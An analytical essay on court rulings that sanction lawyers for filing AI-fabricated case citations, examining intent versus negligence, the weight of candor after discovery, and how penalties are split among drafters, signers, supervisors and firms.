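In *Derence V. Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense, et al* (2026), Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina went further and found that a lawyer who hadn't checked his brief had "knowingly submitted" false material. Fivehouse was challenging a change in the drugs that a military health programme covers. Rudy Renfer, who had been a government lawyer in the district for 17 years, filed a brief against him in December 2025. The cases Renfer cited were real, but he quoted sentences they don't contain and described rulings the judges never made.

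When Fivehouse pointed this out, Renfer said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He didn't mention AI then, or in the statement he read out at a hearing in March 2026. He admitted using it only when Numbers took him through the false passages. He said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. Numbers didn't believe his account of the circumstances, partly because the deadline had still been a week away.

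Renfer might have known that the quotations were false. He might have known only that nobody had checked them. Or he might have known neither, since he testified that he "could have sworn" he had edited the brief. Numbers argues roughly as follows:

1. Renfer chose to draft the brief with an AI tool and told his assistant to file it.
2. So he intentionally submitted a brief containing false material.
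3. People are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do, and everyone can now foresee that AI tools will invent legal authority.
4. Renfer's evasiveness afterwards supports the conclusion that he acted knowingly.

The second step is true only in a weak sense. Someone who posts a letter with a spelling mistake intends to post the letter but doesn't intend the mistake. The third step doesn't establish intent, because a foreseeable result is what makes a person negligent. Numbers cites a section of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, but that section defines intent more narrowly. The person must want the result or believe that it is substantially certain.

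The remaining evidence is Renfer's evasiveness, which shows that by early 2026 he knew his use of AI would look bad. A lawyer who had knowingly skipped the check would behave like this, but so would one who was ashamed of the problem but discovered it only when Fivehouse complained. The evasiveness is even weaker evidence that he knew the quotations were false when he filed them. Fivehouse only had to look at the cases to find out, so a deliberate fraud would have been as irrational here as in *Cohen*.

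The best-supported conclusion is that Renfer knew the brief was unchecked. He said he had meant to verify what the AI wrote, which implies he knew it needed verifying. If he also realised when he filed the brief that he hadn't done so, he was reckless, like lawyer C. That is serious, but it doesn't mean he knew the quotations were false.

Numbers also argues that excusing lawyers who don't verify AI output would encourage the practice and leave courts without an effective way to police it. This is a good reason to punish unchecked filings, but it doesn't make them knowing. He may not have needed to call them that. In a footnote, he doubts that courts must always find bad faith to use their inherent power for sanctions other than legal fees, and adds that Renfer's misrepresentations and lack of candor would meet that requirement anyway. Renfer had already lost his job, so Numbers gave him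 a public reprimand and no fine.

### England and India

English judges have less reason to read words like "knowingly" broadly, because they have penalties for plain negligence. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) sets out the range of penalties. The most serious is a conviction for perverting the course of justice, which requires an intention to interfere with justice and carries up to life imprisonment. Well before chatbots, one barrister deliberately had another person put a fake authority before a court. He was sentenced to 12 months in prison and later disbarred.

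Contempt of court is next, and it carries up to two years in prison. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so "mere negligence" isn't enough. Lawyer B, who seriously suspects a fake, may well be in contempt. C is harder to classify, because people can honestly believe something while knowing they might be wrong. D isn't in contempt.

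Negligence is enough for a wasted costs order, which makes a lawyer pay for expense that their conduct caused. Judges can also strike out the case, criticise the lawyer publicly or refer the lawyer to the professional regulator. Sharp expects a referral to be appropriate in most cases of false citation and thinks public criticism alone will rarely be sufficient. So an English judge can make D pay the other side's costs and report D to the regulator without accusing D of dishonesty.

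Sharp and a fellow judge heard two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five nonexistent cases for a homeless client. When the other side asked for copies, she drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". She told Ritchie, the judge who first heard the case, that she had copied one of the citations from a list she kept. He rejected this, because a case that doesn't exist can't have got onto a list through research. He found that she had cited the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", and ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each.

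Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising they were AI-generated. Sharp saw no evidence that the cases had come from those summaries. She thought Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. Both would be contempt, but in the second scenario the contempt would be the false denial, and the careless citation itself would still not qualify.

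Sharp nevertheless decided against contempt proceedings. The facts would have been hard to settle in a summary procedure, Forey was very junior, and a case against her alone couldn't have resolved questions about how her chambers had trained and supervised her. Sharp referred her to the regulator and said the decision not to pursue contempt was "not a precedent".

The solicitor in the second case, Abid Hussain, had relied on legal research by his client, who was claiming £89.4 million from two banks. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Hussain had less excuse than Schwartz in *Cohen*, because he knew the research came from a client. Sharp called his conduct a "lamentable failure" but accepted that he hadn't realised the cases were fake. One of them carried the name of the judge hearing the application, so a deliberate trick "was always going to fail".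 She found no basis for contempt proceedings and referred him to his regulator too.

A 2026 case involving the law firm Pinsent Masons ended similarly. A junior associate had accepted an invented quotation from a statute, and the firm then sent the court a misleading explanation written with help from its AI program. The judge publicly criticised the firm but didn't start contempt proceedings, because he saw no deliberate dishonesty. The Supreme Court of India gives this account in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), but its own rule is much simpler.

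The Indian court has made two statements on the subject, and it is easy to confuse them. In February 2026, in the Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026), the judges said that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They were talking about a trial judge, who had relied on four invented precedents. The statement about lawyers came in July, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, where the same two judges declared that an advocate who cites AI-generated judgments without verification commits misconduct. (They described a judge's reliance on such material more mildly this time, as a "serious lapse".)

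Under the July rule, failing to verify is itself the offence, so nobody has to work out what the lawyer believed about the cases. This is more straightforward than the North Carolina approach because it punishes the omission without calling it something else. But it leaves open how severely to punish different lawyers. The court asked the Bar Council of India to form a committee on that question, and the committee will still need to distinguish D from B if it wants the penalties to be proportionate.

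### Whether publicity proves recklessness

Judges who take a strict view often rely on how well known the problem is. Sharp wrote in 2025 that the risks of using AI for legal research "are now well known", and Numbers complained that fabricated authority keeps appearing despite wide publicity. As an argument that careless lawyers are really reckless, it goes like this:

1. Since 2023, news reports, court rulings and professional bodies have all warned that AI tools invent cases.
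2. So any lawyer who uses such a tool now knows about the risk.
3. A lawyer who knows about a substantial risk and files unchecked citations anyway, without a good reason, is reckless.
4. So any lawyer who files unchecked AI citations is reckless.

The argument is weak at its second step, because publicity shows what a reasonable lawyer would know, not what this particular lawyer knew. Furman recognized this difference in 2024. He found it surprising that Cohen thought Bard was a search engine, given the press coverage and Google's on-screen warnings that Bard might be wrong, but he had no basis for disbelieving Cohen.

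Even if almost every lawyer has by now heard about fake citations, many of those who end up in front of a judge may not have. Suppose that 95% of lawyers who use a chatbot know that it can invent cases, and that 2% of those who know file its citations unchecked, compared with 40% of those who don't. Among 1,000 such lawyers, 19 who know about the risk and 20 who don't will file unchecked citations. If fakes turn up equally often in both groups, about half of the lawyers who get caught didn't know about the risk. These figures are hypothetical, but ignorant lawyers will be overrepresented among those caught as long as knowing about the risk makes people more likely to check.

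Publicity about AI also does little to show what a lawyer knew if the lawyer didn't realise that AI was involved. In *Cohen*, Schwartz thought he was citing another lawyer's research. Someone can also know about chatbots without realising that a summary at the top of a page of search results comes from one.

Evidence about the particular lawyer is usually better. Lindsay filed more fake citations after a judge had ordered her to explain the first ones, so by then she almost certainly knew of the risk. Forey told the court that she knew AI "is not a reliable source". If she did use it, her own statement is better proof of recklessness than newspaper articles are.

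Even recklessness may fall short of bad faith, since Castel's test for conscious avoidance requires awareness of a *high* probability that the case is fake. A lawyer who has only heard that chatbots sometimes invent cases doesn't meet that test, but a lawyer who searches for a case and can't find it, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, may meet it.

Judges can also consider the risk obvious and still be lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a July 2026 Michigan ruling on government lawyers who had cited a nonexistent case. The judge wrote that it "should be obvious" that lawyers must check AI's work, but imposed no sanction. The same day, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel responded to a brief full of erroneous and hallucinated citations with a reminder to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

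Given the publicity, a judge can sensibly presume that a lawyer in 2026 knew about the risk unless the lawyer shows otherwise. Some will show that they didn't know, and those lawyers are negligent rather than reckless. Their negligence is still worse than it would have been in early 2023, when Schwartz first tried ChatGPT, because they have missed far more warnings. In January 2024, for example, the English Bar Council told barristers that misleading a court with a chatbot's inventions, even inadvertently, would count as "grossly negligent".

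## Court rulings on candor and correction after the error is found

Suppose two lawyers make the same careless mistake, and each files a brief with three fake cases. When the opponent complains, one writes to the judge that afternoon, admits that a chatbot supplied the cases and withdraws the brief. The other blames a typing error. Most judges would punish the second lawyer more, and Castel's remark in *Mata* about early honesty points the same way. But they could have any of four reasons for it:

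- The excuse is evidence about the filing. A lawyer who hides where the cases came from may have known from the start that something was wrong with them.
- The excuse is a second wrong, and deserves its own penalty even if the brief was only careless.
- Honesty limits the harm, because the judge and the opponent stop wasting time on the fakes.
- Honesty is a sign that the lawyer will change the habit that caused the mistake.

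These reasons don't always lead to the same conclusion. A lawyer who panics, lies and confesses the next morning has committed a second wrong, but the lie did little harm and is weak evidence of what the lawyer knew when filing.

### Lying about where the cases came from

The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) is the clearest example of the view that a lack of candor after the error is a second wrong. Mike Sethi signed an opening brief for three asylum seekers that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. A law graduate without a licence had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited.

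Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for the hearing. The government's lawyers hadn't mentioned them, so Sethi had a chance to admit the error unprompted. Instead, he asked the court to let him correct two "typographical errors" by substituting real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither supports what he had said about evidence in asylum cases. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, but after a few more questions he agreed it was "possible" that someone had.

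The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They also had to send the ruling to the client, the opponent and the judge in each of their pending cases. The judges wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if the two had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The court treated the careless brief as a breach of competence and diligence, and the excuses as a breach of candor, so it never had to decide what Sethi believed about the cited cases when he filed.

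The judges had to decide what the two lawyers believed when they made their excuses, because the candor rule covers only knowing falsehoods. They inferred that both lawyers already knew these weren't typing errors. That seems right, because "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" and "Udo v. Garland, 32 F.4th 1198" differ in name, volume and page, and anyone substituting one for the other would see this.

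The finding about Rounds's denials is even harder to dispute, because it holds whether or not he knew that someone had used AI. Somebody else drafted the brief, so he couldn't have been certain that no one had used AI, yet he told the judges that he was. Like a lawyer who signs without checking, he gave an assurance he had no basis for, when the honest answer was that he didn't know.

The Ninth Circuit also said that, to correct the error properly, the lawyer must tell the court and the opponent at once and explain what kind of error it was and how it happened. Quietly replacing a fake case with a real one isn't enough, because the lawyer, by signing the filing, told the court that the fake case existed, and a replacement doesn't retract that claim. Sethi had tried such a replacement in another appeal, where he described the same "Eduardo" citation only as "incorrect".

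In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), Heather Hersh's reply brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She filed it in a successful appeal against a colleague's sanction for suing without investigating the facts. When the judges ordered her to explain how she had verified the brief, she wrote that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". They asked which ones, and she named six databases. Four were free sites, and the judges found none of the false quotations in the case summaries there. The other two were AI products. Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked directly, and even then said it had just organised her arguments and broken up long paragraphs.

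Elrod fined Hersh $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Like the Ninth Circuit, Elrod treated the misleading answers as a further wrong. The court also concluded from them that Hersh had not verified the brief, because she never described any steps she had taken to do so. This is a fair inference, since a lawyer who had checked would be eager to say how, but it doesn't show what Hersh believed about the quotations.

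The two penalties are hard to reconcile. Both courts found that counsel had been repeatedly evasive about an unchecked brief, and Hersh's brief had many more false items than the one in *Lnu*, yet only Sethi and Rounds were suspended from practising before the court.

Admitting a lie within a week may not spare a lawyer from suspension. *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, describes the Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill, who blamed an intern when a judge questioned his citations. Six days later he admitted under oath that he had used ChatGPT. The state's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, with only 90 days to be served if he completed probation.

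### Refusing to answer, and doing it again

Van Irion and Russ Egli gave no explanation for the more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in their three related appeals against the city of Athens, Tennessee, which arose from a fireworks show. The judges ordered them to supply copies of the cases and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations (Bush, 2026, *Whiting v. City of Athens*). They replied that the order was void because the clerk had signed it, and that its purpose was to harass them. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. As the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out, the ruling doesn't establish whether anyone used AI, presumably because the two never seriously answered.

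To fine the two lawyers under its inherent power, the court had to find bad faith, including an improper motive. Bush reasoned that they had tried to use the courts to get a result the law didn't allow. This reasoning is weak by itself, because a careless lawyer who thinks the cases are real also thinks the law allows the result. Bush added that they had offered no explanation when given the chance, which supports a finding of bad faith if an innocent lawyer would have offered one. But these two had been fighting over the clerk's signature for months and had twice taken the matter to the Supreme Court, so they might have refused to answer regardless of what they knew about the citations.

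Four things made the penalty harsher. Irion and Egli were appealing earlier sanctions when they did this. Courts had already disciplined both of them for lack of candor. They defied the order to explain, and their written response was disrespectful. Their history suggests they will do it again, and the defiance is a second wrong. Disrespect doesn't fit any of the four reasons for caring about candor, unless it also suggests they won't change.

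Repeated misconduct decided *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, as Failla describes the case. Steven Feldman represented Affable, which a toy company had sued over its trademark. In June 2025, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found fake cases in Feldman's brief and gave him a day to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely claimed that he had already told the judge.

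When the judge ordered him to explain himself, Feldman sent an apology that invoked the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. He wrote that, unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, he had acknowledged his errors immediately. To support the contrast, he presented words from an online article about *Mata* as a quotation from the case itself. A few weeks later, before the hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case.

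In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. She considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, whom he had harmed, whether there was a pattern, whether and when he corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. All four reasons for valuing candor bear on that list, but she called the continuing pattern the most remarkable part of his misconduct. It is also better evidence of his state of mind than an excuse would be. Whatever he knew in June, a judge had warned him before he filed the later papers. (His first excuse didn't help him either. He told MacMull that he had been "unable to verify certain citations", which suggests he knew they were unverified when he filed them.)

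In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, lawyer Stephen Brigandi filed corrections that fixed very little. According to Vaquill AI, he cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations across three briefs. After the other side identified the first two fakes, he filed a notice of errata that didn't address them, and a week later he filed a reply containing six more. His amended briefs removed the fakes but kept the statements of law they had supported, without citations. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". According to the ABA Journal, he also wrote that the plaintiffs and their lawyers had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid or apologetic".

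The two orders in the case total about $110,000, but little of that punishes dishonesty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that Clarke set the $15,500 fine using a formula an Oregon appeals court had recently developed, which charges $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The fine therefore depends on the number and type of errors, not on the response to them. The other $94,704.38 was for fees and costs, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). Much of that pays for work that a prompt and full withdrawal would have made unnecessary, so the lack of candor raised the total mainly through the harm it caused.

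Clarke's heaviest penalty for the failure to correct the fake citations was to dismiss the plaintiffs' claims permanently. That is less unfair to the client than the result in *Flycatcher*, because there was evidence that one of the plaintiffs had probably produced them with AI herself.

The Ohio Supreme Court suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely on November 24, 2026, in what looks like the most severe penalty of all. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge told her to produce them, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. At a contempt hearing, she first offered three different cases and admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

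The complaint that led to Wilson's suspension covered five client matters, so the suspension doesn't show how lying about AI citations would be punished on its own. In one of the matters, a dispute with a company hired to repair a commercial building's roof, her clients later won $625,000 from her for malpractice. The federal judge fined her $7,500 for the fake cases, about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed in all. In the AI matter, the disciplinary board found that she had argued a point without legal support and had knowingly disobeyed a court. By her disciplinary hearing, she hadn't paid any of the fine.

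### What honesty has earned

The best outcome for an honest lawyer came in another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*. The law firm Buchalter had filed a request for legal fees that cited two fake cases. According to the ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, the lawyer responsible admitted it, the firm promised to train its lawyers, and Judge Michael Simon imposed no formal sanction. Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the firm and its client also gave up the associated fees. Simon said he was satisfied with the remedial steps, which limited the harm and made a repeat less likely.

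In May 2026, a judge in Maine also imposed forward-looking sanctions on Kelly Guagenty, who had filed AI citations without checking them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) says that the judge ordered Guagenty to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at the firm to prevent such errors.

Candor has helped other lawyers less. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming gave the drafter credit for his candor but still fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. In *Doiban*, decided in March 2026, the Oregon appeals court applied the formula it had devised, which Clarke also used, to at least 15 fabricated citations and nine invented quotations. The total was $16,500. The court reduced that to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and set up new procedures,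 and partly because the lawyer's response predated the formula.

In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Lee v. R&R Home Care* (2025), candor is hard to detect in the penalty at all. David Pellegrin's brief contained one fabricated case and one invented quotation. The judge put him under oath, and he said that he had used Google's Gemini, knew that AI could make things up and hadn't checked. He asked for a lighter penalty than a lawyer in *Nora v. M & A Transport* had received from the same court two weeks earlier, and compared himself with one in *Benjamin v. Costco* in New York:

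| Case | False material | Response | Fine | Disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benjamin* | Several fabricated cases | Expressed regret and took a course | $1,000 | No |
| *Lee* | One fabricated case, one invented quotation | Admitted the AI use under oath and took a course | $1,000 | Yes |
| *Nora* | Three inaccurate citations | Misrepresented where they came from | $1,000 | Yes, and had to take a course |

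The judge in *Lee* praised Pellegrin's candor and said she had taken it into account, but he got the same fine and referral as the lawyer who had misled the court.

Pellegrin's honesty may even have counted against him. By admitting that he knew the risk, he put himself in the same category as lawyer C, who is reckless, whereas a less honest lawyer could have claimed never to have heard of the problem and looked like D. If judges used candor only as evidence of what a lawyer knew, an honest answer would sometimes hurt the lawyer who gave it. Judges need one of the other reasons to give such a lawyer any credit.

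They also need to make early confession cheaper if they want to hear about errors that nobody else has found. Suppose a lawyer discovers a fake in a brief already filed. Let *q* be the chance that someone else will notice it, *P* the penalty for being caught after staying silent, and *C* the penalty for confessing now. A purely self-interested lawyer confesses only if

$$C < q \times P$$

If others notice half of all fakes and the penalty for silence is $2,500 when they do, a lawyer saves money on average by confessing only if the penalty for confessing is below $1,250. If both penalties are $1,000, as in *Lee* and *Nora*, silence has the lower expected cost. The Ninth Circuit wrote that there is "no upside" to denying AI use. That may be true once judges are asking questions, but the government's lawyers in *Lnu* never raised the fakes, and a lawyer who hopes for a similar opponent has an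 incentive to keep quiet. Suspensions weaken that incentive because they make *P*, the penalty for silence, much larger than the fine.

### Objections to rewarding candor

Courts may end up punishing a bad apology more than the error. The lawyer in *Doiban* filed at least 24 false items and paid $10,000, while the lawyers in *Lnu* lost six months of practice over an appeal that cited two nonexistent cases. Some judges do write as though they were judging contrition itself. Bush complained that Irion and Egli had scolded the court when most lawyers in their position ask for forgiveness, and Clarke wanted the lawyers to be "apologetic".

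This is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't apply to lies. The court suspended Sethi and Rounds for telling it things they knew to be false, which would have been wrong even if the original brief had been perfect. Failla made the right distinction when she wrote that she could forgive Feldman's change of tone and his historical references, but not another faulty citation. Judges could make the difference clearer by setting separate penalties for the filing and for what the lawyer said afterwards.

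Separate penalties would also protect a lawyer whose denial is true. Brigandi told the court in July 2026 that he had never used AI. That could be true if his client produced the fake cases, and a false confession would have been no better. He could still have said at the start that the cases didn't exist, that he hadn't checked them and that he didn't know where they came from.

Courts that reward remorse may also teach lawyers to perform it. Hersh is an example. In June 2025, months before the Fifth Circuit questioned her, a judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly in another case. He imposed no fine and wrote that he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence and candor. She swore that her firm had discussed both. About three months later, she filed the brief with 16 invented quotations.

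An apology from a lawyer who has already been caught is easy to make, so it is poor evidence of reform. Reporting an error before anyone asks is much better evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 lawyers who file fabricated citations would do it again. If nearly all 100 apologise when caught, about 20% of those who apologise would still do it again. But if half of the other 80 report the error unprompted, and only two of the 20 repeaters do, then 42 lawyers come forward and about 5% of them would do it again. Judges can apply this idea by giving credit for things that are hard to fake: an early report, a full account of how the error happened, a check of the lawyer's other pending briefs, and payment to the opponent.

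The rulings are weakest at compensating opponents. The fines in *Fletcher*, *Lnu* and *Lee* all went to the courts. Clients can fare even worse. Affable lost its case because the law holds clients to what their lawyers do, although Failla describes no part that it played in Feldman's errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) remarks that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, which means paying for a second lawsuit to recover its losses from the first. But the asylum seekers in *Lnu* won their appeal despite their lawyers, and Bush declined to punish Irion and Egli's client because there was no evidence that he had taken part.

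An Oregon appeals court found a better arrangement in April 2026, when its ruling in *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026) made the lawyers who had filed fabricated law pay the opponent $8,044.25 in fees and gave their client 28 days to file a new brief. *Oregon Lawyer Ordered To Pay Attorney Fees For Use Of AI* (Perez, 2026) describes the case as the first there to offer such fees as an alternative to a fine paid to the court.

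If candor reduces only the fine, a judge can be lenient without reducing the opponent's compensation. An honest lawyer will usually owe less compensation anyway, and the judge doesn't have to weigh anyone's remorse to set the amount. A lawyer who withdraws a brief on the day of the complaint may owe for a few hours of the opponent's research, while Brigandi and his local counsel owe for months of litigation.

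## Court rulings on drafters, signers, supervisors and firms

In *Lnu*, a law graduate wrote the brief, one lawyer signed it and another defended it in court. When people share the work like this, each can blame someone else for the mistake. A judge then has to decide whether to punish the person who put the fake case in the brief, everyone who signed it, their supervisors or the firm.

### The rules on firms and supervisors

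Rule 11(c)(1) makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee "absent exceptional circumstances", even if the firm itself did nothing wrong. From 1989 to 1993, under *Pavelic & LeFlore*, judges could sanction only the lawyer who signed, so firms had less reason to prevent errors than they do now. In *Mata*, Castel made the firm share the penalty because it hadn't shown exceptional circumstances, even though it had since expanded its research subscription and arranged training.

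Judge Kelly Rankin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming pointed out in the *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) that the rule doesn't define "exceptional circumstances".

The conduct of managers and supervisors does matter under the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 covers their responsibility for other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers their responsibility for assistants who aren't lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas quotes the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on how these rules apply to AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them are trained and meet their professional duties. A supervisor's compliance depends on making those efforts, whether or not a fabricated citation gets through.

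So a well-run firm with one disobedient lawyer should be safe from discipline under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, but jointly responsible under Rule 11. Judges haven't separated professional discipline from Rule 11 responsibility this clearly.

### Who paid in six rulings

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit over a hoverboard, Rudwin Ayala of the national firm Morgan & Morgan uploaded a draft to the firm's own AI tool and asked it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions he filed were fake. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, and local counsel, Taly Goody, had not seen the motions, which carried their electronic signatures.

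In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Trent Copeland of the firm Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline. Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, put the material into a brief without knowing or asking where it came from, and nobody at either firm checked it. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, to handle the dispute. He emailed the lawyers that he couldn't confirm two of the authorities. K&L Gates removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen other errors.

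The *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama concerns *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's suit against the former head of Alabama's prisons. William Cranford, of the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for the defence. His supervisor Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT, five of which were false. Cranford corrected typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. The motions also named William Lunsford, who led the practice group. He had skimmed one and hadn't looked at the other.

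*Lexos* was a patent case with five lawyers on the signature blocks. Sandeep Seth, who has his own small practice, got the fabricated material from ChatGPT. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and his colleague Kenneth Kula allowed the briefs to be filed under their names without reading them. Michael Doell, an associate at their firm, Buether Joe & Counselors, made minor edits. David Cooper, the local counsel, read the briefs but didn't check the citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) lists what each paid.

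Less is public about two other orders. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Kearney in Pennsylvania penalized two lawyers differently for their roles in filing at least eight fabricated citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct but only two were fined.

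| Ruling | Penalty | No penalty | Reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth*, February 2025 | Ayala: $3,000 and removal from the case. Morgan and Goody: $1,000 each | Both firms | Ayala wrote the motions. Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the tool this way |
| *Lacey*, May 2025 | Ellis George and K&L Gates: $31,100, jointly and severally | Every individual lawyer | It was a "collective debacle", and the lawyers admitted it fully |
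| *Johnson*, July 2025 | Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford: public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar | Butler Snow, and two lawyers who were each named on one motion | The firm had warned its lawyers and then investigated. The two others hadn't worked on the motions |
| Kearney's order, January 2026 | One lawyer: $4,000 to a legal services charity. The other: must share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group | Neither | The policy is meant as a "lesson" to other lawyers |
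| *Lexos*, February 2026 | Seth: $5,000 and loss of permission to appear. Joe and Kula: $3,000 each. Cooper: $1,000 | Doell | Seth was most at fault. Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" |
| Delaware ruling | Two lawyers: $3,000 sanctions | Local counsel | He got the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway |

### Signing without reading

Rankin held that a lawyer who makes no inquiry can't have acted reasonably, however experienced the colleague they relied on. Morgan and Goody could have seen a problem by glancing at the motions, because the citations to the fake cases had no page references and gave only a year where a full date belonged.

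Opening a few of the cases would have been better still. Only one of the nine in *Wadsworth* was real, so opening any two would have exposed the problem. In *Lacey*, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. A signer who opened five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of these, though some errors were harder to recognise than a missing case.

Signing an unread brief is a separate moral fault. Kula was abroad on a family holiday when the *Lexos* briefs were filed, and he can't have been mistaken about whether he had read them. The argument that a careless signature is a false assurance therefore applies to him even more clearly than to a lawyer who reads the brief but not the cases.

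Signing a brief without reading it is less of a separate fault in law. Rankin's test is whether a reasonable inquiry would have shown that the arguments had no basis in existing law, so a lawyer who signs an unread brief passes if its citations happen to be sound.

The fines also show no consistent penalty for signing a filing without reading it. Judge Julie Robinson, who decided *Lexos*, fined Joe and Kula three times as much as Cooper, who had at least read the briefs. But Joe and Kula were also senior lawyers who showed no remorse, while Cooper apologised. In *Wadsworth*, the lawyers who hadn't read the motions paid only $1,000, as Cooper did. Reading a brief without opening the cited cases does little to catch fakes, so it would be odd if it reduced a fine by much.

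Robinson and Rankin both remarked that a lawyer who hasn't checked a brief can decline to sign it. If lawyers took this advice, briefs might carry fewer names without being checked any more than they are now, but judges would know how many lawyers had checked them. The five names in *Lexos* suggested a lot of scrutiny, but there had been none. Not signing may not be enough to avoid a penalty, though. Robinson cites an Oklahoma case, *Mattox*, in which a lawyer of record who hadn't signed paid $2,000, twice as much as one who had signed without reviewing.

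### What a written policy is worth

Butler Snow's policy helped it a great deal. In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers that AI output could look perfectly researched but be wholly wrong. It required them to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results fully. After the fakes came to light, Butler Snow reviewed 40 of the lawyers' other cases and hired another firm to do the same. Twenty-eight lawyers from that firm checked more than 2,400 citations and found no more fabrications. Judge Anna Manasco concluded that Butler Snow had acted reasonably and released it.

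The firm in *Johnson* also benefited from the type of motion involved. Both motions were discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 doesn't apply to those. Manasco therefore relied on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and looked only at the firm's own conduct. Under Rule 11 the firm would have been jointly responsible by default, as its own lawyers acknowledged. Rankin could have used Rule 11 in *Wadsworth*, but decided not to make the firms explain themselves because Morgan & Morgan had already taken the kind of steps Rankin would have ordered. That may be sensible, but having a policy is hardly the kind of exceptional circumstance that exempts a firm from joint responsibility under Rule 11.

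The policy also had a gap. It covered AI, but Cranford and Lunsford hadn't used AI or known that Reeves had. They had failed to check what a colleague added. Butler Snow's general counsel conceded that the firm needed to "make clear" to junior lawyers that they must verify a filing they sign, even if a senior lawyer sends it to them. The firm so shared some of the fault for which two of its lawyers were publicly reprimanded, but Manasco counted its promise to fix the problem in its favour.

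The same policy made things worse for Reeves, because Manasco treated the firm's warnings as evidence that he had known the risk and ignored it. A warning email can make a firm look careful and its lawyers look reckless, with almost no effort from the firm. Butler Snow's lawyers can't complain much about this, since they had excellent research databases and could easily have checked their citations. An associate at a firm that sends the email but allows no time for checking would be closer to one of Elish's crumple zones.

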